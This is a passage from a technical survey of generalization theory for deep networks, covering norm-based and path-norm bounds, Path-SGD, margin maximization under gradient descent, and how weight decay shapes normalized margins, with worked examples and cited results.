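Recent work mostly tries to exploit structure that the product of norms does not capture. Ledent and colleagues use the observation that training tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. They measure a matrix by the sum of its singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions), each raised to a power $p$. At $p=2$ this is the squared Frobenius norm, and as $p$ approaches zero it counts the nonzero singular values, which gives the rank. One can choose $p$ separately for each layer after training. If all layers use the same $p$, the bound grows with the product of spectral norms raised to the power $p/(p+2)$, so at $p=1$ a product of 1,000 contributes a factor of 10.

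The drawback is that the bound again depends explicitly on the width. When $p$ is close to zero, the number of examples needed is about the width times the rank times $L^2$, ignoring logarithms. For five layers of width 1,024 and rank 10, that is 256,000 examples, which is far less than 35 trillion but still more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, drop the product altogether. For fully connected networks they bound the generalization gap, in simplified form, by

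$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{L}(h_l+h_{l-1})\,d_{\text{eff},\,l-1}},$$

where $h_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $d_{\text{eff},\,l}$ is the number of directions in which the outputs of that layer vary appreciably across the data. They prove that this can be exponentially smaller than a spectral-norm bound. In their experiments it decreased as the networks grew, because larger networks squeezed their data into fewer directions. One difficulty remains. The version they prove without extra conditions depends partly on the unknown distribution of new data. Computing it from the training set alone requires a further condition, and how to verify that condition is an open problem.

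Another approach builds norm control into the network. Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization*, study networks that use smooth activation functions and divide each unit's incoming weights by their length. With suitable scaling, no hidden layer can increase the distance between two inputs, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{L/n}$ at any width. Because the normalization prevents a large product of norms, the result has little bearing on ordinary networks, where the product can grow. As of November 2026, most norm-based bounds still contain a product of weight norms, according to *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*.

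These improvements give only limited support to the normalized margin as a predictor of generalization. Li and Xu's bound is tighter because it accounts for how the data spread out inside the network, and it does not depend mainly on the margin or the size of the weights.

### Can a loose bound still rank networks?

Defenders of norm-based measures can reply that a bound's numerical value doesn't matter. Bounds of 240 for one network and 480 for another are useless as guarantees, but the network with the lower bound may still generalize better. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) notes that a ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation of the measure, so an oversized constant doesn't affect it. Bartlett and colleagues used their own theorem for comparison when they compared normalized margins on AlexNet instead of evaluating the bound.

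This answers the objection that the bounds are vacuous, and it weakens the objection from Gastpar and colleagues. Their argument compares situations with different true labels, but someone choosing between two networks usually has one task in mind.

A bound that is too large can still rank networks correctly, but only if it is too large by a similar factor for all of them. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment, the excess grew with the size of the training set, so the bound ranked networks trained on more data as worse when they were better. Depth and width could cause the same problem, since the bounds in the table depend on them differently. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile. None of the theorems establishes for which kinds of differences between networks a normalized margin ranks them correctly. Finding out requires experiments in which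 the networks differ in depth, width, batch size and amount of data, as well as in their labels.

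## Theory: path norms and what they change

As the two-layer example showed, rescaling a hidden unit can change the product of layer norms without changing the function or the path norm. Dividing the margin by the path norm therefore removes one source of error in ranking networks. There are also generalization bounds that use the path norm as the denominator.

### Computing the path norm in one pass

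Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (*Path-conditioned training*, 2026) estimate that ResNet18, a standard image network, has about $10^{53}$ paths. Jiang and colleagues compute the squared path norm without listing the paths, by squaring each weight and running a forward pass on an input of ones. Replacing each weight with its absolute value instead of its square gives the absolute version of the norm.

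In the worked example, the hidden units then compute 3 and 1, and the output is $3\cdot1+1\cdot2=5$. This works because no weight or input is negative, so ReLU changes nothing and each path adds its full product to the output. The squared version gives $9\cdot1+1\cdot4=13$.

The shortcut fails with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of values and so drops paths that the norm has to count. In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) give a tiny network where the pass returns 1 although the path norm is 2. They fix this by adding up the values instead of taking the largest.

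### Rescaling, and the comparison with layer norms

Rescaling leaves the path norm unchanged because it doesn't change the product of the weights along any path. It multiplies a hidden unit's incoming weights by $c>0$ and divides its outgoing weights by $c$. Every path through the unit uses exactly one weight of each kind, so its product changes by a factor of $c\cdot\frac1c=1$. All other paths use none of these weights.

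The path norm is also never larger than the matching product of layer norms, which uses the largest row $\ell_1$ norm of each matrix. To see this for a network with one output, follow the vector of ones through the absolute weights. After the first layer no entry exceeds $\|W_1\|_{1,\infty}$, and each later layer multiplies the largest entry by at most its own largest row sum. Hence

$$\|w\|_{\text{path}}\;\le\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_{1,\infty}.$$

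In the worked example, the product is $3\cdot3=9$. Rescaling the first hidden unit so that each hidden unit's incoming weights add up to 1 lowers the product to $1\cdot5=5$, which is the path norm. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) shows that, for layered networks in general, the path norm is the smallest product that rescaling can achieve.

The gap between the path norm and the product of row norms can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one hidden unit has incoming weight $M$ and outgoing weight 0, while another has incoming weight 0 and outgoing weight $M$. Each path contains a zero weight, so no signal gets through and the path norm is zero, but the product of row norms is $M^2$.

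The path norm can still be larger than the spectral product. In the worked example, the path norm is 5, while the spectral product after rescaling is 3.61. The path norm limits how far the output can move when no input entry moves by more than 1, whereas the spectral product limits it when the whole input moves by a distance of 1. These bounds therefore measure the size of the data differently, and either can be smaller. For example, an image with 3,072 entries all equal to 1 has a largest entry of 1 but a length of about 55.

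### The bound for two layers, and for more

For a two-layer network with one output, the path norm appears almost immediately. Let $w_j$ be the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$ and $v_j$ its outgoing weight. Since positive factors pass through ReLU,

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)=\sum_j v_j\|w_j\|_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x),\qquad u_j=\frac{w_j}{\|w_j\|_1}.$$

The network is a weighted sum of normalized units, and the absolute values of the coefficients, $|v_j|\,\|w_j\|_1$, add up to the path norm. For a fixed total, the sum correlates most with random signs when all the weight is on the single unit that correlates most with them. The Rademacher complexity of the network is therefore at most twice the path norm times the complexity of a single unit, where the factor of 2 allows for negative coefficients. Removing the ReLU does not lower the complexity, so a unit's complexity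 is at most that of a linear function whose absolute weights add up to 1. Such a function correlates most with the signs when it uses a single input coordinate, and choosing the best of $D$ coordinates increases the complexity by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\ln D}$.

With Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro's constants, the result is as follows. If no input entry exceeds $B_\infty$ in size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every two-layer network with path norm at most $\phi$ satisfies

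$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;\hat E_\gamma(f)+\frac{8\,B_\infty\,\phi}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2D)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The width does not appear in the bound. For $L$ layers, the proof picks up a factor of 2 per layer, so the constant 8 becomes $2^{L+1}$.

For a two-class problem with as many images and pixels as CIFAR-10, the middle term is 0.11 times $B_\infty\phi/\gamma$ for two layers and 0.85 times for five. The output never exceeds $B_\infty\phi$, so $B_\infty\phi/\gamma$ is at least 1 whenever some training example has a margin above $\gamma$. A five-layer network with ideal weights could therefore barely get an informative guarantee, whereas the spectral bound was at least 240 in the ten-class case. With six layers the term is at least 1.7. According to Gonon and colleagues, Barron and Klusowski removed the exponential factor in 2019, leaving $\sqrt{L+\ln D}$.

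The squared path norm has no such guarantee independent of width. If we copy a hidden unit $H$ times and divide each copy's outgoing weight by $H$, the function and the sum of absolute products stay the same, but the sum of squared products falls by a factor of $H$. A wide enough network can thus have a tiny squared path norm whatever function it computes. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that beyond two layers only the absolute version controls generalization without a limit on width. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) derives its bound for the squared version from the absolute one.

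### Path-SGD

Ordinary gradient descent is sensitive to rescaling of the weights. For example, a network with one input equal to 1 and one hidden unit with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 1 has an output of 3. If the loss falls by one unit for each unit the output rises, a gradient step with step size 0.1 changes the weights to 3.1 and 1.3, and the output to 4.03. The weights 30 and 0.1 also give an output of 3, but the same update rule changes them to 30.01 and 3.1, and the output to about 93.

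Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, avoid this by giving every weight $w_e$ its own step size:

$$w_e\leftarrow w_e-\frac{\eta}{\kappa_e}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_e},\qquad \kappa_e=\sum_{\text{paths through }e}\ \prod_{e'\neq e}w_{e'}^2 ,$$

where $\eta$ is the common learning rate and the product runs over the other weights on the path. This approximates the steepest descent when we measure distance between two networks by the change in their path products. If we multiply a weight by $c$, its gradient shrinks by $c$ and $\kappa_e$ by $c^2$, so the step grows by $c$, in proportion to the weight. In the example, both starting points lead to an output of 3.20. Computing all the $\kappa_e$ costs about as much as processing one more training example per batch.

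A 2015 paper compared Path-SGD with plain stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, an optimizer with adaptive step sizes. The networks had two hidden layers of 4,000 units and were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographed house numbers. When randomly chosen hidden units were rescaled before training, by factors of about ten, the other two optimizers' errors were often too high to appear on the plots, while Path-SGD's error curves did not change. From ordinary starting weights, Path-SGD often trained faster and sometimes ended with considerably lower test error, though plain stochastic gradient descent generalized slightly better on CIFAR-100. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, Path-SGD converged much faster on every dataset except MNIST.

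The better test errors are only weak evidence that the path norm predicts generalization. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro attribute them to an implicit bias of the optimizer, but they plotted losses and error rates, not path norms or margins.

*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) extended Path-SGD to recurrent networks. More recently, Lebeurrier and colleagues used the same geometry without changing the optimizer. They rescale the starting weights once so that gradient descent on the weights matches gradient descent on the path products as closely as possible. On CIFAR-10, this reached the same accuracy in 1.5 times fewer epochs (passes through the training data), which shows faster training but provides little evidence about generalization.

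### Path norms of real image networks

Until 2023 the path-norm bounds covered only simple architectures, so nobody could evaluate them on the networks people use. Gonon and colleagues extended them to any ReLU network whose connections contain no loops. A skip connection, which carries a signal past some layers, creates shorter paths. A bias acts as a weight from an extra input that always equals 1. Average pooling is a layer with fixed weights, as is batch normalization once training is over. Their proof first rescales the units so that the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to 1, then removes one unit at a time instead of one layer at a time.

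For ResNets, their bound on the average error rate over random training sets is

$$\hat E_\gamma+\frac{8B_\infty}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{L\ln 45+\ln(2.5\,D\,k)}\;\cdot\frac{\phi}{\gamma},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $\phi$ again limits the path norm. Depth now enters only through a square root. On ImageNet, with about 1.27 million training images in 1,000 classes, the factor in front of $\phi/\gamma$ is 0.18 for ResNet18, so the bound is informative only if the path norm is less than about six times the margin.

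It is nowhere near that. Gonon and colleagues measured these values on publicly available trained networks:

| | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of $\phi/\gamma$ | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Path norm | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | overflow | overflow | overflow | overflow |
| Square root of squared path norm | 250 | 110 | $2.0\times10^{8}$ | $2.9\times10^{9}$ | $8.9\times10^{10}$ |

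"Overflow" means the computation exceeded about $3.4\times10^{38}$, the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can hold. Even with $\gamma$ set to the largest training margin, roughly 30, the bound for ResNet18 only limits the error rate to about $10^{28}$. The squared values are much smaller, but this is less encouraging than it looks because width alone can shrink them.

The path norm of these networks also grows with depth, although deeper ResNets are generally more accurate. Part of the jump between ResNet34 and ResNet50 may not be due to depth, because the three largest networks use a newer set of pretrained weights.

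Gonon and colleagues pruned a ResNet18 by repeatedly removing the smallest 20% of its remaining convolutional weights and retraining it. After 19 rounds, which leave about 1.4% of those weights, the path norm had dropped from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{17}$. The path norm kept shrinking throughout, but test accuracy was above that of the full network only for the first 11 rounds and then fell below it. They also trained ResNet18 on subsets from one half down to one thirty-second of the images and found no clear trend in the path norm. This is at least better than the spectral product in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment, which grew in proportion to the size of the training set.

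A follow-up by the same group, *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (2024), gives a bound on how much a network's output can change when its weights change. Guarantees for networks with pruned or rounded weights need such a bound, and this one does not depend on how the units are scaled.

### Tighter results for two-layer networks

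Path-norm bounds below 1 exist for small architectures. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace each unit's incoming weights $w_j$ with their change since the start of training, $w_j-w_j^{(0)}$:

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|v_{kj}|\,\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\|_2 .$$

Here $v_{kj}$ connects hidden unit $j$ to class $k$. Weights in wide networks often move little during training, so this sum can be much smaller than the ordinary path norm. The bound depends only logarithmically on the width, apart from a separate term for the hidden units' initial outputs. Lei and Xie report values of the bound below 1 for heavily overparameterized networks. Unlike the path norm, the sum is not invariant to rescaling, because rescaling a unit after training changes its weights but not their starting values.

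Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, study two-layer networks with a single input and prove a bound in terms of the norm of the parameters. It concerns the gap in logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, between the training labels and fresh labels. If the output stays between $-B$ and $B$, the gap is, up to logarithms and constants, at most

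$$\left(\frac{\ln(1+e^{B})^4\,\|\theta\|_2^2}{n^2}\right)^{1/5}.$$

If the norm stays fixed, ten times as much data lowers the bound by a factor of 2.5. Qiao and Wang show that a path norm can replace $\|\theta\|_2^2$. This path norm is the sum of $|w_jv_j|$ over the hidden units that switch on or off within the range of the data.

With one input, the network's function is a line with bends. Hidden unit $j$ changes the slope by $|w_jv_j|$, so the path norm limits the total change in slope. To fit alternating labels at $n$ evenly spaced points between $-1$ and $1$ with margin $\gamma$, the slope must change by about $2\gamma n$ at nearly every point, or about $2\gamma n^2$ in total. This $n^2$ cancels the $n^2$ in the bound, so the bound doesn't shrink as data are added. The path-normalized margin of such a network is at most about $1/(2n^2)$, however large its raw margin.

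Their paper also shows why the norm is needed. Qiao and Wang construct networks that fit any labels with arbitrarily large margins, and the loss around these networks becomes flatter as the margins grow. A flat loss, which small changes to the weights barely affect, is therefore not enough to make a network generalize, though some researchers expect it to be.

All of this work mostly treats the path norm as a quantity to measure after training. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) instead adds it to the loss as a penalty and proves generalization bounds for the resulting two-layer networks. Ordinary weight decay also implicitly penalizes a path norm in two-layer ReLU networks.

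### What the path norm still misses

Although the path norm is invariant to rescaling, networks that compute the same function can still have different path norms. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights, and their outgoing weights are $M$ and $-M$, their contributions cancel for every input, but the path norm adds both and grows with $M$. The path norm also counts every path as active, while on a real input many ReLUs output zero and block the paths through them. This can greatly overstate how large the network's outputs get. For ResNet18, the path norm would allow scores of around $10^{30}$, but the actual margins are no larger than about 30. Gonon and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an average over the paths that typical inputs activate, but the measure would then depend on the data as well as the weights.

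Reusing features also doesn't lower the path norm. If two units take input from the same lower unit, giving each its own copy of that unit leaves the path norm unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, for any function a layered network can compute, the lowest possible path norm can be reached by a network in which no hidden unit feeds more than one other. They consider this a drawback because much of the appeal of deep networks is that they can learn general features once and use them many times.

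Modern architectures pose further problems. The toolkit does not cover attention, the core operation of language models, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so its output is not a sum of inputs times fixed path products. Smooth replacements for ReLU, such as SiLU, are not homogeneous, so networks that use them lack the rescaling symmetry.

Normalization layers pose a different problem for path norms. LayerNorm divides a signal by its own spread, so multiplying the weights just before it by 10 leaves the output essentially unchanged, but a path norm that leaves out the normalization still grows tenfold. Batch normalization is easier to handle after training, because its divisor is then a fixed number that we can absorb into the weights. During training, the divisor depends on the current batch. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015)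 proposed a family of data-dependent measures that includes Path-SGD and batch normalization as special cases.

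## Theory: how weight decay raises the normalized margin, and when it stops the network fitting its data

The bounds above apply to the trained network and offer little insight into how training might produce a large normalized margin. Weight decay is one way to increase the margin, but gradient descent already increases it without decay, so the effect of decay has to be measured against training without it.

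### Training without weight decay

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary training raises a smoothed version of the normalized margin once the network fits its data. They divide the margin by $\|\theta\|_2^L$, where $\|\theta\|_2$ is the length of the vector of all the weights and $L$ is the number of layers. For two classes and the exponential loss, which charges an example with margin $\gamma_i$ the amount $e^{-\gamma_i}$, the smoothed version is

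$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\ln(1/S)}{\|\theta\|_2^{L}},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\gamma_i}.$$

The example with the smallest margin contributes the largest term to $S$, so $\ln(1/S)$ lies between the smallest margin minus $\ln n$ and the smallest margin. As the weights grow, $\tilde\gamma$ approaches the true normalized margin. The theorem covers homogeneous networks under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once $S$ is below 1, which implies that every training example has a positive margin, $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases.

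The proof compares how fast the top and the bottom of the fraction grow. Write $R$ for $\|\theta\|_2$. By homogeneity, moving the weights straight outward changes margin $\gamma_i$ at a rate of $L\gamma_i/R$. Gradient flow on $S$ therefore lengthens the weight vector at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{L}{R}\sum_i\gamma_i e^{-\gamma_i}\;\ge\;\frac{L}{R}\,S\ln\frac1S,$$

because no margin is smaller than $\ln(1/S)$. Meanwhile $S$ falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, which is at least $(dR/dt)^2$. Together these give

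$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\ln\frac1S=\frac{-\,dS/dt}{S\ln(1/S)}\;\ge\;L\,\frac{d}{dt}\ln R .$$

The proportional growth rate of $\ln(1/S)$ is therefore at least that of $R^L$. Any movement perpendicular to the weight vector adds to the weights' speed and makes the inequality strict, so the smoothed margin stops rising only when the direction of the weights stops changing. Lyu and Li extend the result to cross-entropy, to gradient descent with small steps on smooth networks (which excludes ReLU), and to margins divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms.

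The process this result describes is slow. The length of the weight vector grows only like $(\ln t)^{1/L}$, where $t$ is training time. At that rate, a two-layer network that has trained for 1,000 steps must reach about $10^{12}$ steps before its weight vector doubles in length. In 2019 Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant learning rate, and after 10,000 epochs its normalized margin was only about 0.00018. The gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so they also tried raising the learning rate to compensate. With that change, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, and the training loss fell below $10^{-800}$.

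They saw the same rise in a network with biases, which is not homogeneous, but could not prove it. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, later proved a version for networks that become nearly homogeneous as their weights grow, including networks with skip connections. The weights grow at the same logarithmic rate. The starting condition is stricter, since training must first bring the loss below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity.

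Neither theorem guarantees that the normalized margin reaches its maximum. Maximizing it is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019) prove a similar equivalence in *Theory III* when each layer has its own norm. Gradient descent approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this minimization problem, where no small change to the weights gives a first-order improvement. Such a point maximizes the normalized margin for a linear classifier but need not do so for a deep network, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) also stresses.

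### What a vanishing penalty guarantees

In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) study the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. They prove that, as the strength of the penalty goes to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimizer tends to the largest value that any network of the same architecture can reach. The theorem holds at any depth and width, provided the network is homogeneous and the architecture can fit the training data.

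The argument compares two networks of equal norm. Let $\theta_{\lambda'}$ be the global minimizer for a penalty of strength $\lambda'$, let $R$ be its norm, and let $\gamma_{\lambda'}$ be its smallest normalized margin. Take the weights with the largest possible normalized margin, $\gamma^\star$, and scale them to norm $R$ as well. Both networks pay the same penalty, so the minimizer must have the lower cross-entropy. For two classes, its cross-entropy is at least about $\frac1n e^{-R^L\gamma_{\lambda'}}$, from its worst example alone, while the other network's is at most about $e^{-R^L\gamma^\star}$. Hence

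$$\gamma_{\lambda'}\;\ge\;\gamma^\star-\frac{\ln n}{R^L}\quad\text{approximately, for large }R.$$

We still need to show that $R$ grows without limit as $\lambda'$ goes to zero. If $R$ stayed bounded, the cross-entropy would stay above some positive constant. But a large enough multiple of the maximum-margin weights makes the cross-entropy tiny, and a small enough $\lambda'$ then makes the penalty on those weights tiny too. Their sum would fall below that constant, so the bounded solution could not be the minimizer.

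The penalty must be extremely small for the theory to guarantee a normalized margin close to the maximum. In a two-layer network, $R^2\gamma^\star$ is roughly $\ln(1/\lambda')$, so the margin is guaranteed to fall short of the maximum by at most a fraction of about $\ln n/\ln(1/\lambda')$. With 1,000 training examples, guaranteeing a margin within 10% of the maximum would require a $\lambda'$ of around $10^{-30}$. Wei and colleagues also prove a cruder bound for finite penalties. If $\lambda'$ is below some fixed power of $1/n$ and training brings the penalized loss to within a factor $a\le2$ of its minimum, the normalized margin is at least $\gamma^\star/(10\,a^{L/2})$ for the squared penalty.

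This all assumes that training gets near the global minimum, which gradient descent may not do. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds it in a polynomial number of steps for two-layer networks of infinite width, under smoothness conditions that ReLU does not quite meet. They leave the question open for networks of finite width. Widening the layers never lowers the largest attainable normalized margin, and for two-layer networks this margin stops rising once there are $n+1$ hidden units.

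They also construct a task where the difference matters for test error. Each input has $d$ coordinates. The label is $+1$ if the first coordinate is $\pm1$ and the second is 0, and $-1$ if it is the other way round. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. Four hidden units suffice:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

This network gives every example a margin of 1 with a path norm of 4, whatever the value of $d$. The global minimizer under a small penalty must have a comparable margin, and its test error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The neural tangent kernel, by contrast, describes very wide networks whose hidden features barely move from their random starting values. With up to about $d^2$ examples, every predictor based on this kernel has a test error above a fixed constant.

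In a 2018 simulation, Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 200 synthetic examples from the same starting weights, once with a penalty of strength $\lambda'=0.001$ and once without. Training error reached zero within 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, the penalized network had a larger normalized margin and higher test accuracy. The starting weights were deliberately large, which puts the unpenalized network close to the kernel case and exaggerates the penalty's benefit. Later sweeps over many strengths of decay, such as those by Huang and Li, show improvement only up to a certain strength.

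Stronger decay can raise the normalized margin sooner, even though the theorem alone seems to favor as little decay as possible. By the theorem, no finite penalty can give a larger minimum margin than the limit as the penalty goes to zero. But initial weights that do nothing to fit the data still count in the denominator, and without decay the rest of the network outgrows them only at the logarithmic pace above. Decoupled decay multiplies them by $1-\lambda$ at every step, so with $\lambda=0.0001$, less than 1% of their initial size is left after 50,000 steps.

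### Weight decay as a penalty on paths

For two-layer ReLU networks we can say exactly which property of the function the squared penalty controls. Let hidden unit $j$ have incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weight $v_j$. The arithmetic mean of two nonnegative numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, so

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\|w_j\|_2^2+v_j^2\big)\;\ge\;\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j\|_2 ,$$

with equality when $\|w_j\|_2=|v_j|$ for every unit. Rescaling a unit can always achieve that equality without changing the function. A network that minimizes the penalized loss must therefore be balanced in this way, or rescaling would lower the penalty for free, and its penalty is then $\lambda'$ times the sum on the right.

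That sum is nearly the path norm, except that it measures incoming weights by their Euclidean length instead of by the sum of their absolute values. With $D$ inputs, the path norm is between 1 and $\sqrt D$ times as large. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) contains this equivalence, and *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) extends it to networks with a bias that the penalty leaves out. Since the sum adds up absolute values, it favors solutions that use few hidden units, just as an $\ell_1$ penalty on the coefficients of a linear model favors solutions that use few inputs.

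In deeper networks, *PathProx* (2022) shows that each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights must again have equal norms at the minimum. The same inequality applied to whole layers gives $\sum_l\|W_l\|_F^2\ge L\big(\prod_l\|W_l\|_F\big)^{2/L}$, so weight decay also pushes down the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which appears in the bounds of Golowich and colleagues.

The balancing has an awkward consequence for anyone measuring margins. Take the two-layer network from the background section, with first-layer weights 3 and 1 and output weights 1 and 2. Balancing gives the first unit two weights of $\sqrt3$ and the second unit two weights of $\sqrt2$:

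| | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 15 | 10 |
| Margin | 3 | 3 |
| Margin / Frobenius product | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Margin / spectral product | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Margin / path norm | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The Frobenius-normalized margin rises by more than 40%, although the function is unchanged. Weight decay does this kind of rescaling during training. Under gradient flow without decay, the difference $\|w_j\|_2^2-v_j^2$ stays constant because rescaling does not change the loss. With the penalty, the difference shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda't}$, whatever the data are. For plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda'=0.0005$, it halves about every 7,000 steps.

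So part of a measured rise in a normalized margin under weight decay can come from rescaling alone, which cannot affect test accuracy. An experimenter can check for this by also computing the path-normalized margin, or by balancing the units before measuring.

### The square loss

Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins, but the square loss does not, since it asks for outputs of exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, show how decay favors large normalized margins in this case too. They write the network's output as $\rho$ times that of a network whose layers all have Frobenius norm 1, so $\rho$ is the layer-norm product. If $m_i$ is the normalized margin of example $i$, the penalized loss is

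$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-\rho\,m_i)^2+\lambda'\rho^2 .$$

Without the penalty, any network that fits the labels exactly has $\rho\,m_i=1$ for every example, so its normalized margin is $1/\rho$. Networks with very different margins can all reach zero loss, and which one training finds depends on how small the starting weights were. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) shows that even for a single ReLU unit, no function of the weights exactly describes which zero-loss solution training finds, though the Euclidean norm of the weights does so to within a factor of 2.

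With the penalty, suppose that all the normalized margins equal $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\rho$ to zero gives

$$\rho=\frac{\mu}{\mu^2+\lambda'},\qquad \rho\mu=\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\lambda'}<1,$$

and substituting this $\rho$ back in gives a penalized loss of $\lambda'/(\mu^2+\lambda')$. That value falls as $\mu$ rises, so the tie is broken in favor of large margins. With $\lambda'=0.001$, a solution with $\mu=0.1$ has a penalized loss of 0.091 and one with $\mu=0.2$ has 0.024. The outputs fall slightly short of their targets, reaching 91% and 98% of them.

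Xu and colleagues report that decay also makes the result depend less on the starting weights, and they prove that training on small batches with decay biases the weight matrices toward low rank. Ledent and colleagues later used this low-rank structure in their bounds. Xu and colleagues hold every layer except the last at norm 1 in their model, and they assume that training avoids poor local minima. In ordinary training, decay acts on all the layers, which makes it easier for the whole network to shrink to zero.

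### Decoupled decay limits the norms directly

The results on weight decay so far use the penalty form. For decoupled decay, as in AdamW and Muon, a simpler argument limits the weights. Suppose each step subtracts $\alpha U_t$ from a weight matrix, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the update $U_t$ has norm at most 1, and suppose decay removes a fraction $\lambda$ of the matrix first. Then

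$$\|W_{t+1}\|\le(1-\lambda)\|W_t\|+\alpha .$$

Applying this repeatedly gives

$$\|W_t\|\;\le\;(1-\lambda)^t\,\|W_0\|+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\big(1-(1-\lambda)^t\big),$$

so the norm ends up no larger than about $\alpha/\lambda$. Common software sets $\lambda=\alpha\lambda'$, with $\lambda'$ as the number the user chooses, and the limit is then $1/\lambda'$. The learning rate drops out of the limit but sets how long the starting weights take to fade, about $1/(\alpha\lambda')$ steps.

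The optimizer determines which norm this limits. Muon replaces each update with a matrix whose singular values are all close to 1, so the limit applies to the spectral norm. With $\lambda'=0.1$, each layer's spectral norm ends up at most about 10, and the spectral product of a five-layer network at most about 100,000. Versions of Muon that multiply the update by a constant scale the limit by the same factor. With Adam, most entries of the update are around 1 or smaller, so the limit applies to individual weights. This restricts the layer norms much less, since a 512-by-512 matrix whose entries are all 10 has a spectral norm of 5,120.

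The limit on the norms restricts how confident the network can be. It does not by itself stop the network from classifying its training data correctly, because scaling all the weights down leaves every predicted class unchanged. With Muon and $\lambda'=1$, the spectral product is at most about 1, so for inputs of length 1 and ten classes the cross-entropy cannot fall below about 1.4, compared with 2.3 for a uniform guess.

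Limiting the network's confidence changes which examples most influence training. Cross-entropy scales each example's gradient by the probability the network still gives to wrong classes. When the network's weights can grow freely, this probability soon falls close to zero for well-fitted examples, and the few examples with the smallest margins supply most of the gradient for the rest of training. When the weights are tightly limited, every example continues to contribute substantially, and the combined gradient from the majority outweighs that from the exceptions. Training then favors the average margin over the smallest one and may leave some examples misclassified.

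*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the normalized margin for a general norm and studies how Adam and Muon tend to increase it. In all its results the weights grow without limit, which decoupled weight decay prevents. The norm bound above therefore describes the denominator of the normalized margin under AdamW and Muon, but there is no matching theorem for the full ratio. Layers whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights need separate treatment, because shrinking those weights changes the effective step size but not the function the network computes.

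### A toy model of too much decay

A toy model makes the trade-off concrete. It is a deliberate simplification, and its numbers should not be carried over to real networks.

Take a two-layer ReLU network with the squared penalty and the exponential loss. Suppose each training example carries exactly one feature, and each feature has its own hidden unit, which is inactive on all other examples. Let $c=|v|\,\|w\|_2$ be the amount of weight that the network spends on a feature. Each of the $k$ examples that share the feature then has margin $gc$, where $g$ is the margin per unit of weight. By the balancing argument, the penalty on the unit is $\lambda'c$. The terms of the objective that involve this feature are

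$$\frac kn\,e^{-gc}+\lambda'c .$$

Raising $c$ from zero lowers the loss at a rate of $kg/n$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\lambda'$. The network therefore learns the feature only if

$$\lambda'<\frac{kg}{n},$$

and in that case the examples end up with margin $gc=\ln\dfrac{kg}{n\lambda'}$.

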